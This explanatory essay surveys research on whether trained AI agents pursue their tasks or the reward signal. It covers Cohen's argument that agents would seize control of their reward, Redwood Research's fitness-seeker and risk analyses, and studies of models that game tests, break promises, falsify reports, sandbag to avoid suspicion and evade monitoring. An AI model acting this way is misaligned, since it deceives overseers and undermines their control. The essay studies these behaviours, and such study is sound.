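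A limit on average harm can violate independence. Suppose a robot must deliver as many strawberries as possible while crushing no more than one a day on average. Plan A delivers 5 and crushes 1. Plan B delivers 9 but crushes 2, so A is better. Now suppose a coin flip decides each day whether the robot follows its plan or does nothing. Plan B then delivers 4.5 strawberries a day on average and crushes 1, while plan A delivers only 2.5, so B is better. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the reward hypothesis does not cover such goals. A designer who wants a safety limit might prefer to keep the limit and give up the hypothesis. David Abel, one of Bowling's co-authors, was later more critical of the hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas.

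Silver and colleagues argued that a robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen clean would need a wide range of abilities, including getting young children to make less mess. *Reward is not enough* (2022) replies that the robot could also keep the kitchen clean forever by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. This is a good objection to a carelessly chosen reward, but a robot whose goal was the clean kitchen itself, rather than the reward, might do the same.

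An agent never observes some results of its actions. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes how to replace an unobservable reward with the agent's own expectation of it, as u\* does. Suppose the robot can pack strawberries in foam or paper, only one of which protects them, and it never learns which. It gives foam a 60 percent chance of being the right one. By the replacement reward, foam is worth 0.6 and paper 0.4 whichever material works, so a robot that uses foam gets the highest possible score. By the real reward, an agent that knew the right material would score 1, and the robot would average 0.4 less. A designer who looked only at the replacement reward would miss the shortfall caused by the robot's ignorance.

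### Acting to make predictions come true

The case from definability is addressed to engineers. A more sweeping one comes from neuroscience, where the *free-energy principle*, developed by Karl Friston, describes all living things as systems that avoid surprising sensations. "Surprise" is a technical term here for how improbable a sensation is under the agent's model,

surprise = −log₂ P(sensation | model)

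measured in bits. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise, so an agent that keeps its free energy low also keeps surprise low. It can do this by changing its predictions, which is perception, or by changing what it senses, which is action.

*Active inference* is the part of the theory that concerns action. We usually explain drinking by a desire to quench thirst and a belief that water will do it. Active inference replaces both with a prediction. You predict that you are drinking a glass of water, sense that you aren't, and remove the error by drinking. If this is how people work, all our goals are in a sense about our own sensations, and they evidently don't stop us from looking after the world.

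An obvious objection is that a dark, silent room offers almost no surprises, so a creature that wanted to avoid surprises should find such a room and stay there. In *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), written as a conversation between Friston, Thornton and Clark, Friston answers that surprise depends on the creature's model as well as its sensations. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* similarly distinguishes how much sensations vary from how surprising they are given a particular model.

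Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1 in 1,000 in any minute and divides the rest equally among eight outdoor scenes. A minute in the dark room then produces −log₂(0.001), or about 10 bits, of surprise. A minute outdoors produces about 3 bits, even though the scenery keeps changing. For a cave animal that expects darkness 99 percent of the time, a minute in the room produces only about 0.01 bits, so it should stay. Friston points out that such animals exist. He compares other creatures in a dark room to a football fan who arrives at an empty ground and stays surprised until finding an explanation, such as having come on the wrong day.

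But the fan's example also shows how a creature could stay in the room, by working out where it is and starting to expect darkness. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), raise this as a general puzzle about active inference. A thirsty person can remove the prediction error by drinking or by no longer predicting a drink, and the second is often easier. Hunger wouldn't drive the creature out, because hunger in a dark room is perfectly predictable. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there with his eyes shut and correctly predicting that he will get hungrier and hungrier and then die.

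One possible solution is to make some predictions impossible to revise, such as "I drink when I'm thirsty". But people on hunger strike or keeping a religious fast seem to revise such predictions. We could add exceptions for these cases, but with enough exceptions the prediction would just describe what people do. Sun and Firestone compare this to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that such an explanation could fit any behaviour. Similarly, if we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, it is hard to imagine an action the theory couldn't explain.

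One defence, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) in *Curious Inferences*, is that an agent that wants low prediction error in the long run will explore, and so will leave the room. This explains curiosity better than it explains giving to charity or riding a rollercoaster, which Sun and Firestone had already offered as counterexamples. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, treat goals as predictions with high *precision*, which the brain weights heavily against contrary evidence. Some of these predictions come from our biology, others from habit or from parents and peers. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, summarise the view as a bias towards optimism, in which we predict full bellies and then act to fill them. But a student who is sure of failing an exam doesn't normally try to fail it, so the theory needs some independent way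 to tell which confident predictions work as goals.

A review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raising the dark-room objection again, and repeats Friston's answer that surprise is always relative to a model. That answer shows that avoiding surprise need not lead to a dark room, but it does so by building the creature's way of life into the model beforehand. Friston calls the result a deliberate tautology, like the idea that the fit survive, and Clark worries in the same conversation that the theory is too accommodating. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* distinguishes agents with prior preferences from agents without them, and only those with preferences act to get the sensations they favour. A designer would still have to choose the preferences without guidance from the theory.

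Friston's answer also does not cover artificial sensations. An animal that expects sunlight and company will leave a dark cell, but a machine that supplied the sensations of sunlight and company would meet the animal's expectations perfectly. Similarly, a strawberry robot that predicts strawberry images can make its prediction come true with the picture. The robot would avoid this if it made predictions about the fruit itself, as a hidden cause of the images, but its goal would then be about the world as its model represents it, which is the kind of goal Hibbard proposed.

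### A machine that only wants a good score

In AI safety, the usual nightmare is a *schemer*, an AI that behaves well during training because it has a long-term goal and is waiting for a chance to pursue it. An AI that wanted only to do well in training would have no such goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from an organisation that studies how to use untrustworthy AI systems safely, describes a family of such motives. A *fitness-seeker* wants to score well, or wants something closely tied to scoring well, such as remaining in use. The differences within the family matter for safety:

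| Type of AI | What it wants | Why it is more or less dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Return-on-the-action seeker | The reward credited to its present action | It could hardly take over the world in one action |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | The reward for its current episode, a group of actions that share a reward | The danger grows with the length of the episode |
| Deployment influence-seeker | To be the AI that does the work after training | It would give up reward to stay in use |
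| Schemer | Something it can get only with lasting power | It may hide its aims until it can win |

Reward-seekers should be easier to catch than schemers. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in an isolated container and see what it does. A schemer has reason to behave, because misbehaving might stop developers from deploying it. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should set its reward to the maximum, since it doesn't care what happens afterwards. A reward-seeker would also be useful for monitoring other copies of itself. If developers ask one copy to check another's work, the first copy gets reward for reporting misbehaviour but not for covering it up.

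Such an AI may also be easy to satisfy. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.6 for honest work on a hard task. If it tries to seize control of the scoring, it will get 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 60 percent. Now suppose its developers promise a reward of 1 for anything short of dangerous behaviour, and the AI is 99 percent sure that they will keep the promise. It should then try to seize control only if it is more than 99 percent sure of succeeding. Redwood Research calls this *satiating* the AI. It requires developers to give up very little, unlike a bargain with an AI that wants the world's resources.

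Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) suggests creating such a motive on purpose. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and training that rewards it may teach an AI much worse motives. Before the main reinforcement learning begins, developers could give the AI a harmless desire to score well on its current task. When flawed training then rewards a hack, it should strengthen this desire rather than a desire to deceive or gain power, much as a spillway lets floodwater escape without destroying the dam.

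For example, an AI in training might be unable to get its code to pass the tests, then find and use a command that ends the program early and earns full marks. After training, the developers tell the AI that it will get full marks whatever it does. The command no longer gains it anything, so it should try to fix the code and, if it fails, admit this to the user.

Redwood Research compares the AI's wish to score well to a student's wish for good grades, and doesn't want it to concern a number stored in a computer. If a teacher records a mark wrongly, the student can still take pride in having done what the teacher was looking for. In the chain from the strawberry to the reward, this goal is attached to the evaluation, not the reward itself. The developers can then satisfy it by announcing that the scoring function returns the maximum, as long as the AI believes them. The AI therefore has to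 be credulous about scoring, and its motives have to stay stable while it works.

The proposal could fail in several ways. An AI may hack out of habit, not to raise its score, in which case satisfying its desire for a good score would not stop the hacking. It may also come to associate its skills with scoring, and stop trying hard once a perfect score is certain. Making the desire prominent could cause more hacking in training, and an AI that plans for its score might be better at scheming than one that relies on a collection of learned tricks.

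Once the AI's wish for a high score is satisfied after training, its useful work has to come from its remaining motives, which include helping the user with the actual task. The greatest uncertainty is whether any such motives will remain. If score-seeking explains all of the AI's good behaviour in training, it may have crowded out the wish to help, and a satisfied AI would have no reason to do anything useful. Redwood Research was running experiments on the idea when it published the proposal, which describes the spillway as a backup for when other methods fail.

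### Securing the signal

A goal that is easy to achieve may still be worth great effort to defend. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued this in 2022 in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, and Cohen explains the argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box (the "distal" model) or by the number the camera reads (the "proximal" model). It can test which is right by holding paper with a different number on it in front of the lens.

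If the agent believed the distal model, it would try to improve the world. Once the paper has shown that the camera's number is what counts, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
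3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments to tell the models apart cost it little.
5. With enough freedom to act, it could probably gain the power to secure its reward, and it would find out how.
6. It would probably beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest it could win.

The fourth assumption depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose it earns 0.8 per step by honest work, gives the proximal model a probability of 0.1, and could earn 1 per step if that model is right. Testing the model takes one step, so the agent gives up 0.8. If it cares about the next million steps, the test is worth about 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 20,000. If it cares about only five steps, four remain after the test, which is then worth only 0.1 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.08. That is less than 0.8, so the agent keeps working. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted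 agent would be an exception. A chess program would be another, because "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that scores the game.

The interviewer suggested that a capable agent might just alter its own memory so that the reward always reads 1. Cohen answered that this wouldn't be enough, because people would notice and shut it down. It would also have to take over, much as Ring and Orseau's mortal reinforcement learner uses the delusion box and then guards its own existence. Even then, it would always have something else to guard against, such as a comet. An agent already almost certain of maximal reward would still use more energy to become slightly more certain, since its goal gives it no reason to save energy. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for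 resources that leaves people without the energy to grow food. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

Some alignment researchers, such as Alex Turner, object that reward is a way to select agents and need not be something the agents want. The proof by Bowling and colleagues gives this some support, since an agent can act as a reward function prescribes without wanting a reward signal. Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games must treat the score as evidence about what to do if it is to do well. This seems right for agents that must discover their goals as they go, but less convincing for agents that already understand what their users want. Determining which kind training produces requires evidence from trained systems.

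Cohen also doubts that other machines could keep such an agent in check, because it could offer its guards maximal reward forever for staying quiet and they would have no reason to refuse. Redwood Research's case for reward-seeking guards depends on the guards expecting developers to stay in control of the rewards. *Fitness-Seekers* concedes that a guard might let an attack through if the attacker promised to reward it later. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how capable the agents are and how far ahead they look, since an AI that wants a good score for the next ten minutes has neither the time nor a reason to build defences against comets.

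### How an unambitious AI could still cause a disaster

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) accepts that fitness-seekers would be safer than schemers but describes four routes by which they could still lead to people losing control. The analysis is openly speculative. Only the last route resembles Cohen's, and the other three don't require an AI that can defeat humanity.

The most immediate danger is *Potemkin work*, which looks good wherever anyone might check it and is poor everywhere else. This matters most when people rely on AI systems for AI safety research, because mistakes in that field are hard to see. Capabilities research is easier to check, since researchers can run the new system and measure it. An AI that cares only about its score could therefore speed up capabilities research while filling safety research with plausible errors. People could then give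 AI systems more and more responsibility based on assurances that nobody had properly tested.

Fitness-seeking may also be unstable. After training ends, an AI that wants reward may realise that there is none left to get, and it is unclear what it would want then. If one copy settles on an ambitious goal, it has reason to recruit others through shared memory files or message channels. Copies that care only about their current reward have little reason to resist or to spread their own outlook. Redwood Research gives an example of a trait spreading between instances: a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. That case shows that an odd trait can spread through what a model reads, but not that a plan to gain power would spread the same way.

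Third, an AI that is easy to satisfy is also easy to bribe. A criminal, a foreign government or another AI could promise it reward in return for help against its developers. Even without being contacted, the AI may start helping whoever seems likely to gain power if it expects them to reward their helpers later. This risk remains unless developers can train the AI to respond only to incentives that they provide.

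The last route is *outcome enforcement*, in which a very capable AI takes what it wants because force has become more reliable than cooperation. Promising the AI full marks delays this, but an AI that is sure enough of winning may trust its own control over the rewards more than it trusts people's promise. Developers would probably notice misbehaviour well before then. If they trained against whatever they caught, they might select for AI systems that hide their motives better, including influence-seekers and schemers.

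Redwood Research suggests remedies that use the AI's interest in its score. Developers can improve how they score safety research late in training, and a fitness-seeker should adapt quickly, because it mainly has to learn what earns reward now. Developers can also be consistently honest about how they score, so that the AI believes them when they describe a new standard. These remedies help as long as people can recognise good work. An AI with a goal about the world might do good work that nobody could check, but its designers would first have to give it the right goal.

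### Choosing actions by approval

All these agents pursue some outcome, whether a strawberry on a pedestal or a high score. *Approval-directed* agents are an attempt to do without such goals. They choose each action for the approval a human would give it. The human may approve of planting strawberries today because they will be ripe in June, but the agent itself doesn't choose actions for their later effects, either on the world or on its own observations.

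Suppose a robot will work for 100 steps. Fetching a strawberry earns an approval of 0.9. Rewiring the supervisor's button earns 0 at that step, but the button then gives an approval of 1 at every later step. A robot that maximises total approval compares 100 × 0.9 = 90 with 99 × 1 = 99 and rewires the button. An approval-directed robot considers only the current step, so it compares 0.9 with 0 and fetches a strawberry. It makes the same choice at the next step. It has no reason to protect its future approval or to prevent people from switching it off tomorrow.

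Whether this is safe depends on what the supervisor is judging. If the supervisor judges a proposed action from an accurate description of it, holding a picture up to the camera will score badly. If the supervisor judges afterwards from the camera image, the picture may score well. A short horizon prevents long plans to gain control of the evaluator, but it doesn't prevent this trick, because the robot can raise the picture in a single step. The robot also won't take a strange-looking step if nobody can foresee how it would help a month later, even if it would have been the best thing to do.

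*Fitness-Seekers* discusses a related training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer judges where each action is likely to lead and adds a term to that action's reward based on the judgement. This lets developers strengthen or weaken each action separately, instead of giving one reward for a whole episode. Redwood Research thinks this method could produce an AI that cares only about the return on its present action. Unlike an ideal approval-directed agent, that AI would want the credit it actually receives rather than the approval its action deserves.

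Redwood Research suggests a way to use such an AI on long tasks. After training, the developers set the approval term to zero and give a single reward at the end, credited equally to every action. The AI then gets the most reward for each action by contributing to the final result, so it should normally work as well as an AI that wants reward for the whole episode. It might be safer, because an AI that cares only about the return for its current action has less opportunity to plan a takeover across many actions. But when all the actions share a reward, the AI has the same incentive at each of them to seize it. There are arguments that the AI would find it hard to coordinate this across actions, but Redwood Research considers them very fragile and takes little assurance from them.

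## Do trained AI systems pursue the task or the signal that scores it?

AIXI pursues reward because Hutter defined it to. A language model's developers choose what to reward during training, but they don't specify its goals and have to find out by experiment what goals, if any, it has afterwards. Cohen's argument that an advanced agent would take control of its own reward applies only if training produces systems that pursue reward.

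### What a reward does during training

Suppose a strawberry robot in training fetches a strawberry and earns a reward of 0.9, when its recent average (the baseline) is 0.5. A simple training method called REINFORCE then changes the robot's internal settings in proportion to

(reward − baseline) × ∇ log P(action | observation)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change that makes the action more probable. The difference here is +0.4, so the robot becomes more likely to fetch a strawberry when it next sees an empty pedestal. With a reward of 0.1, the difference would be −0.4 and fetching would become less likely. The reward affects how the robot changes, but it need not reach the robot's camera or any other input. In principle, the robot could finish training without ever representing reward.

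In 2022, Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning need not produce reward maximisers, though several prominent writers assumed that it did so more or less by definition. He proposed thinking of reward as a "cognition-updater", which strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward by reaching for a strawberry it has recognised, training strengthens the connection between recognising and reaching, and the robot may end up caring about strawberries. Turner also doubted that a desire for reward could develop, because training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the system already has them, and he assumed that early in training it would not. Similarly, people value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

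This argument shows that reward need not become the goal, but it doesn't rule that out. If a robot fetched the strawberry because it expected a reward, training would strengthen its tendency to act on that expectation too.

### Gaming the task or seeking the reward

Language models have since become known for cheating at programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted him. In December 2025 he answered that it didn't, because "reward hacking" had long referred to two different things. One is *specification gaming*, which Anthropic describes as satisfying the letter of the training but not necessarily its spirit. A model does this when it writes a program that merely contains the answers a test expects. The other is optimising reward for its own sake, for example by tampering with the mechanism that delivers it. The strawberry robot would be doing the first if it fooled its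 supervisor with a plastic strawberry, and the second if it pressed the supervisor's button. Turner thinks that almost all the reward hacking seen so far is specification gaming.

Turner's main evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on tasks that invited increasingly serious gaming, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. Turner says it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, but the paper reports 45 of 32,768, or about one in 700. The higher figure still supports his claim that tampering was rare. However, the experiment was meant to test whether gaming can develop into tampering at all, and it found that this occasionally happens.

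Turner withdrew one of his old arguments because language models are trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before they receive any reward, so they may well start with thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022. But he predicts that no system trained by reinforcement learning will become one "spontaneously", and he described the kind of published result that would prove him wrong. He also warned that a model's written reasoning can't establish whether it is a reward optimiser, because it may mention reward for several reasons. He added that nobody had good experiments on reward optimisers that don't tamper.

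Some commenters thought that he had drawn the line in the wrong place. One argued that OpenAI's model o3 seemed to aim to "solve the task", where "task" meant something closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, and could include interfering with the tests. This commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, but expected that more training of this kind might make smarter systems at least partly fitness-seekers. Another described a model that had to speed up a program and instead changed the timer to read zero. It isn't obvious whether this is gaming or tampering. A third suggested locating each trick on the causal chain, and counted the timer, like a camera, as an input to the reward function. On that view, changing the timer resembles holding a picture of a strawberry up to a camera, except that the evaluator is looking through the camera.

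Turner's distinction is useful, but it leaves out an important possibility. A model might know that its user wants one thing and its grader rewards another, and do what the grader rewards. Such a model would understand the task and might still not care about the reward as a number.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for models of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception and related behaviour. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be any process that scores the model in training, tests it later or monitors it in use.

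A model that serves its user and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about the grader. Højmark and colleagues did this by training the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One claim the documents presented as accepted fact was that OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to programs that use list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test and do what it thinks the testers want. The documents described only what the grader rewards and never showed a model acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

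An early version of the method changed the model's beliefs about one authority at a time, and it failed. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law and started using comprehensions. The same could happen with the grader, since a model might use the grader's preferences to infer what its users want.

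In the final method, the grader and a second authority always disagree. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is

R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where R is the share of programs in which that copy uses comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 90 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the gap is 70 points. A model that sided with its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

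Percentages can hide a strong effect when a rate is already close to 0 or 100, so the study mostly reports the gap in log-odds:

ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

For rates of 90 and 20 percent this is about 3.6.

The researchers used three coding style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping at them. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an imaginary EU regulation that models should have little reason to follow. They also matched the amount and variety of text about each authority.

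To check that the method doesn't favour the grader regardless of the model, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the authority that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, though, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its role least well. They may be right, but that would make a null or negative result hard to interpret when nobody knows which authority a model aims to please.

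A second check used models from outside the project. Redwood Research had trained two open models on programming tasks in a way that taught them to cheat by changing the tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was already 33 points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, and it rose to 86 after this training. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which matches Redwood Research's impression that this model had taken to cheating less strongly. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest a general readiness to follow the grader.

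### Promises and falsified reports

The study mainly examined a training run that OpenAI had designed to improve o3's capabilities. The run included no safety training, so its results don't describe the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues retrained 36 copies of each of four versions of the model, saved at different stages of the run, to cover every pair of authorities, every choice of style and both directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

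Averaged over these tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early versions to the late ones, whether the grader was compared with the users, the leadership or EU law. Gaps within pairs that excluded the grader hardly changed. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and one task about promises, but smaller and mixed on moral dilemmas and a set of realistic programming exercises.

The researchers also tested a choice that could do more harm than using the wrong quotation marks. New documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while the leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then got a task it couldn't complete without it.

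| Version of the model | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one example the researchers picked, the late version recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, made the promise and broke it. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The gap was again small early on and large later.

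The late version of the model was already breaking its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise nine times in ten, even though its developers' leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. An evaluator who saw only that result would think the model was honest.

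The gaps for the other pairs of authorities stayed small. They would have grown too if later versions were just better at absorbing documents, or reasoned for longer and so were more likely to remember them. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations and found none that accounted for the results. But the evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks, and the retraining may have changed the models in ways that nobody measured. The method also compares only the authorities that the researchers chose, so some other authority, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, might influence the model more than the grader does.

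Even a perfect measurement of the grader gap would not reveal whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A scheming model that wanted to avoid modification would follow the grader as closely as one that valued good marks. The gap shows a model acting on what the evaluator will accept, but it is little evidence of whether the model would set its own reward, because these tests never gave it the chance. The study is therefore compatible with Turner's prediction about reward optimisers, but it contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning leaves a model caring only about the tasks it was trained on.

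Other evidence suggests that large models take the evaluator into account. Højmark and colleagues report that Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model pursuing only its score would have submitted the perfect solution, unless it was also trying to avoid being caught. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found internal activity that tracked how easy a task was to exploit. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

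### When a model marks its own work

In the strawberry robot's chain, the evaluator stands between the robot and its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* instead let models set their own reward. It trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run used REINFORCE for 500 rounds under one of three conditions.

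| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The last two conditions differ only in whether the grade counts.

The summaries showed the effect most clearly. Under Selfgrade, Llama's reward climbed to about 0.95 while the external score of its summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under Control. Models that set their own reward graded their summaries about 0.92 higher, on average, than the external score did. But grades were already about 0.55 too high under Honest, where inflating them gained nothing, so we can attribute about 0.37 of the gap to control over the reward. The rest may be overconfidence, or it may come from the external score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference version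 and can undervalue a good summary that uses different words. On film reviews, where right and wrong answers are clear, the inflation was only about 0.20 under Selfgrade, with little or none under Honest.

The study includes a proof that wireheading yields more reward than honest work. If honest work gives a reward of at most r per step and a full grade always gives 1, then choosing the full grade gives at least 1 − r more per step, or 0.8 when r = 0.2. The proof doesn't imply that the model should do bad work, because a good summary and nonsense receive the same reward if both are graded 1. Mistral still got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The poor summaries under Selfgrade are therefore weak evidence that the model had learned to work against its task, since nothing in its training rewarded a better summary.

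The result also fits both sides of the argument about reward. REINFORCE makes high grades more probable whenever they lead to reward, whether or not the model has any notion of reward. A model that has merely learned to write high numbers would therefore produce the same curves as one that inflates its grade to get reward. Either way, designers should not let a model's own grade determine its reward. The paper warns that separating the two may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

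### Satisfied agents that don't solve the task

A designer might hope to make tampering harmless by limiting how much an agent can gain from it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this with small neural networks that learned to play simple grid games. In the main game, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t earned 1 − 0.9 × t/640, so a solution in 17 steps earned about 0.98.

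The agents also had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up, and to operate doors. Each need began at 0.5, grew slightly with every step and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The agent's *drive* D was the sum of the squares of its three needs, and at each step it earned an extra reward equal to the fall in D. When we add up these rewards over a whole game, the intermediate values cancel:

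total extra reward = D(start) − D(end) ≤ 3 × 0.5² = 0.75

An agent can't exceed this limit by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, because the needs have to grow back before it can relieve them again, and their growth counts against it. In half of the main comparison, Metoyer also gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it at the start of a game earned the whole 0.75 at once.

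Across four settings, 71 of 80 training runs produced an agent that solved the game when it had no reset action, and only 2 of 80 did so when it had one. In a second game, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. Further runs in one of the settings for the first game show what made the difference:

| Reward during training | Runs that solved the game |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task and needs, no reset action | 20 of 20 |
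| Task and needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| Task and needs, each reset costs 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Task and needs, each reset costs 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| Task and needs, each reset costs 1 | 20 of 20 |

The needs greatly helped the agent learn until it could satisfy them without doing anything. After that, they hindered its learning.

This did not earn the most reward available. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer examined 200 layouts of each game and found that, wherever agents had trained with the reset, resetting once or twice and then solving the game earned at least 1.46. The best plan was to take the easy reward and also do the task. The ideal agent in the delusion-box argument neglects the world because doing so serves its goal, whereas Metoyer's agents neglected it because they never learned how to earn more by also doing the task.

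The agents hardly learned anything, and by the end of training they still chose among seven actions almost at random. They used the reset on between 6 and 27 percent of steps, compared with 14 percent for an agent choosing at random. They often picked up the key but opened the door in only about one game in six. They probably failed because relieving a need earns almost nothing when the need is already near zero, so they lost the small rewards that would have led them to the door. But more than half of the agents with only a task reward succeeded without these small rewards, so the reset must have interfered with learning in some other way too.

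Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the main rounds of experiments and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. One failed hypothesis was that a cost of 0.1 would be too low to stop the tampering. The comparison with the best plan came after the experiments, but it is a calculation about the game and doesn't depend on the predictions.

Redwood Research's proposal to satiate an AI by promising it full marks is meant for systems that have already learned their skills. Metoyer's results suggest that offering easy satisfaction during training could keep a system from learning those skills. But the results come from small networks that started with no knowledge of the world, and a language model that already understands keys and doors might not have this problem.

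### How often current systems cheat

These experiments made it unusually easy for the systems to cheat. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
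| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

One company has a model among the best in this table and another among the worst, so current training methods evidently don't all produce the same amount of cheating. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places.

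Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The agent did free up space, so this failure doesn't involve a false signal. An agent that cared only about the amount of free space could have done the same. A high cheating rate is a good reason not to trust a model with one's files, but it doesn't show where on the chain the model's goal lies.

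The UK's AI Security Institute had found similar problems in July. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of capabilities. In its cybersecurity tests, a model had to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Cheating included looking up the solution on the internet or attacking something other than the target. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. In one run, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible, and the model kept trying until it reached internet services outside the institute's systems. Models didn't always admit to cheating when asked, and reading their reasoning didn't reveal every case. The institute cautions that cheating need not involve an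 intention to deceive.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays a warning that such a model may behave worse when more is at stake. An experiment Anthropic reported in August lends this some support. The company trained a large model on 80 environments that it had picked because they were hackable. In simulated tests, the model then tampered with its reward, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade monitoring. Anthropic found no sign that the model aimed to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond its current episode. Of these results, this one comes closest to the reward optimiser that Turner doubted would appear, but the choice of environments makes it debatable whether the change in behaviour was spontaneous.

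### One behaviour, several motives

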